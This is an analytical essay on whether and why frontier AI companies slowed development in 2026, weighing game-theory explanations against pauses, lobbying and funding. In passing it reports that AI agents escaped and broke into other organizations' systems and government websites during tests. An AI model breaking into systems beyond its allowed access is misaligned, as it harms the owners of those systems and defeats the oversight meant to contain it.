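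Congress did have bills to consider. The version of the Frontier Act introduced in July would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### Who slowed down, and for how long

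Two companies slowed down without waiting for an agreement.

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on some models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Work on Astra that failed new security requirements | From 7 August, with release on 3 September |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | On hold on 18 August, with no end date given |
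| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | 14 days after training each model |

A firm in a prisoner's dilemma halts only if it gains more than it loses by halting. OpenAI may have, since another escape could have brought lawsuits and lost it customers. The halt also fits a shared-catastrophe race, because the danger came from OpenAI's own agents, and it fits a company that fixes a fault and continues. It fits career risk less well, since OpenAI slowed before any rival did. But OpenAI had already caused a public accident, so Altman had more to lose from a second one than from being the only cautious executive.

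Anthropic's response to OpenAI's halt doesn't look like a stag hunt. Anthropic had its own warning in late July, when it disclosed that three of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Yet its delay to pretraining first became public on 26 October, in its share prospectus, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post very critical of the company. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5.5.

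Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's halt, because no accident forced it. In Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei says that the delay wasn't a response to any incident, and that six weeks is a lot when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. However, according to the prospectus, the company delayed the model to protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft. A company has a commercial reason to do that whether or not it fears a catastrophe.

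Commercial interest explains the 14-day wait less easily, because Anthropic gives up some speed and everyone benefits if the wait reduces the danger. The wait is also only about a sixth to a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for everybody. Theories of coordination failure predict such a gap, because a firm will accept a longer delay if its rivals accept it too. But both waits are weak evidence. Anthropic gives up nothing for the longer one unless it becomes law, and *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait.

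Anthropic had held a model back for longer before the summer. Amodei wrote in October that the company kept Mythos from general release from February to June and probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result. If his account is right, Anthropic gave up more than either company did after the break-in.

Nobody has yet seen how a company responds to a rival's *verified* restraint. Outsiders couldn't check the original date for Anthropic's pretraining and won't be able to check when it begins. The evaluator METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but it reported on the speed of progress, not on restraint. It found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which gave any rival that read this a reason to hurry.

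The White House accord doesn't fill the gap either, because the auditors report to each company's own board and competitors learn nothing from them. Companies may also be slow to volunteer bad news. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Amodei attended the September meeting with Trump without disclosing that Claude models had affected government websites, and that Anthropic told officials on 8 October. Anthropic said it briefed them once its reviews were complete.

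### Who spoke first

If career risk kept leaders quiet, they should have spoken only after others had made it safe. Amodei didn't wait for that. On 4 June, before the break-in, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause. According to The Decoder, its policy framework that month included government power to block risky models. But Amodei's reputation rests partly on such warnings, so he had less to lose by repeating them than most chief executives would.

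The support in September looks more like herding, because three rivals joined in soon after a respected competitor spoke. But a stag hunt would produce the same pattern, because after a public call every firm knows that the others have heard it. OpenAI's leaders also weren't only copying Amodei, since Altman had spoken of pacing in July and Pachocki's essay came out six days before Amodei's.

The statements on 30 November appeared too close together for one to have prompted another. Altman and Brockman are unlikely to have drafted theirs in an afternoon. The statements may have coincided because that day was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, or because the companies knew of each other's plans.

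Founders with secure control did behave differently, though not more cautiously. Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body, modeled on the one that oversees American brokerage firms, and many executives supported it. Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang each spoke to Trump against it, and the plan stalled, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Zuckerberg can't lose his job to a shareholder vote and Musk depends less on his backers than most, so fear of dismissal doesn't explain their opposition.

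Their companies' positions explain it better. The three worried that the body would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and xAI were behind those companies, and a laggard that hopes to overtake has less reason to accept limits, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Huang sells chips to all of them. With so few people to compare, we can't tell whether a founder's security or a laggard's interests mattered more. Still, if career risk were the only explanation, executives would feel freer to slow down when nobody can dismiss them, yet two of the hardest to dismiss lobbied the other way. Musk did so around the time he wrote that Amodei was right.

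### What the companies lobbied for

Critics say OpenAI does poorly on Barnett's test, which looks for lobbying in favor of limits on every firm. Axios reported in September that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and computer scientist, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. In October he said OpenAI's own proposals were vague and that it ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company had worked with both parties, the administration and state governments.

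Unless the particular bills were badly designed, the opposition Bores describes fits insufficient doubt better than a prisoner's dilemma. A company can oppose a state law and still want a federal one, because complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive and a single state can't bind the whole industry. But a state audit requirement would normally apply to OpenAI's competitors too, so a company that wanted common limits and saw no federal law coming would have good reason to accept it.

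Anthropic's record is mixed. It endorsed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, in 2025. In June 2026 it said Congress should override state laws only with federal rules at least as strict. In October a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress became public. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Within days an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the part about state laws.

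By contrast, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect companies from liability, according to passages from his November essay quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, agreed with much of the essay but didn't believe that Anthropic would act on it. In a post reprinted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he wrote that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported, and that it contained none of the essay's main ideas. He rejected the idea that the draft was a mistake. His criticism is persuasive about October, since people draft bills to have them enacted. It's less persuasive about Amodei's sincerity, because a company that expects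 Trump to veto anything strong might promote a weak bill as the best it can get. But that would not explain why the draft overrode stronger state laws.

So the companies have asked for binding limits in general but have often resisted or diluted specific ones. Meta and Nvidia have been more consistent. Their chief executives signed a voluntary accord and lobbied against a body that might have constrained them, as one would expect if their doubts about safety were too weak to make them stop deploying.

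### Whether slowing down suits the leaders

Trump's question about industries that ask for ruinous regulation implies that the rules wouldn't ruin them. Vice President JD Vance suspected a "Trojan horse". On this reading, the leading companies want rules because the costs would fall hardest on newcomers.

Some of these costs are already visible. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, which would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 40% for a lab that takes in $500 million. Sacks makes this argument about the small custom models that many businesses use. Amodei's law would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most start-ups but not a new lab trying to reach the frontier.

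The leaders could also profit from an agreement to slow down even if AI were perfectly safe. In the five-firm spending contest described earlier, an agreement to halve spending would triple each firm's expected profit, from 4 to 12. Competition law restricts such agreements because they can raise profits at the public's expense, and Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend that law to form a cartel. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, an argument consistent with either sincere support for pacing or a wish to form a cartel.

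The type of rule a company supports helps to distinguish these explanations. Audits and licences burden newcomers more than leaders. A speed limit, meaning a required wait before a new model can help build the next one, hurts the lab with the best model most, and if it binds only the frontier labs, those behind can catch up. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors should therefore support audits and resist a speed limit. Amodei's November essay proposes both, while Anthropic's October draft had no speed limit, so the incumbent-advantage explanation fits the draft much better than the essay.

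A company that has run short of money might also welcome a common limit. Financial Express (2026) reports that the five biggest cloud companies issued about $35 billion of debt a year from 2020 to 2024, $93 billion in 2025, and about $170 billion in 2026 by September, but considers it too early to conclude that financial pressure explains the calls to slow down. The companies' positions on limits don't support that conclusion either. Meta is one of those borrowers, yet Zuckerberg lobbied against common standards. Anthropic asked for stronger limits eleven days after raising $81 billion in its share offering, when it had less need than before for an excuse to retreat.

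*Same Song, New Ticker* observes that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches and fundraising. Both essays fit this pattern, with the first published ten days before Opus 5.5 was released and the second eleven days after the listing. But Anthropic also published its prospectus and released Fable 5.2 between September and November, and 70 of the 91 days in those months fell within eleven days of at least one of these four events. An essay published on a random day in that period would have had about a 77% chance of falling that close to one.

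None of these companies has had a serious fall in funding since July, so that column of the table remains untested. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its six-week delay made headlines. The reason for the rise is unclear because index funds had to buy the stock that day, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a reason to sell.

### What would separate the explanations

A developer's best response to a rival's verified pause depends on whether the two are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January. If an outside evaluator confirmed to OpenAI that the run had not begun, or that Anthropic had postponed it again, OpenAI would do best to speed up in a prisoner's dilemma and to wait in a stag hunt.

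Telling OpenAI in confidence that a rival was being cautious would also distinguish a stag hunt from career risk. In a stag hunt, this would give the company the assurance it needs to be cautious too. But it wouldn't protect its executives from blame, because their board and investors wouldn't know about the rival's caution.

The next accident could distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a shared-catastrophe race, but only if the company responsible faced no lawsuits and lost no customers. In a prisoner's dilemma, that company would keep deploying, whereas in a shared-catastrophe race it might stop because it had learned how much danger it adds, while its rivals continued.

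Bullock suggests distinguishing a trapped firm from one with too little doubt by writing the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly. The new Congress makes this more practical. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A company risks little by supporting a bill that Trump is certain to veto. The company's position on rules attached to legislation that Congress has to pass would be more informative, because those rules might take effect.

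If funding does fall, the prisoner's dilemma explanation predicts that companies that can pay for AI out of other profits, such as Google, would keep going while their poorer rivals slowed. If Google cut back as sharply as its rivals, with no new evidence about safety or demand, expectations about the boom or fear of standing out would explain its behavior better.
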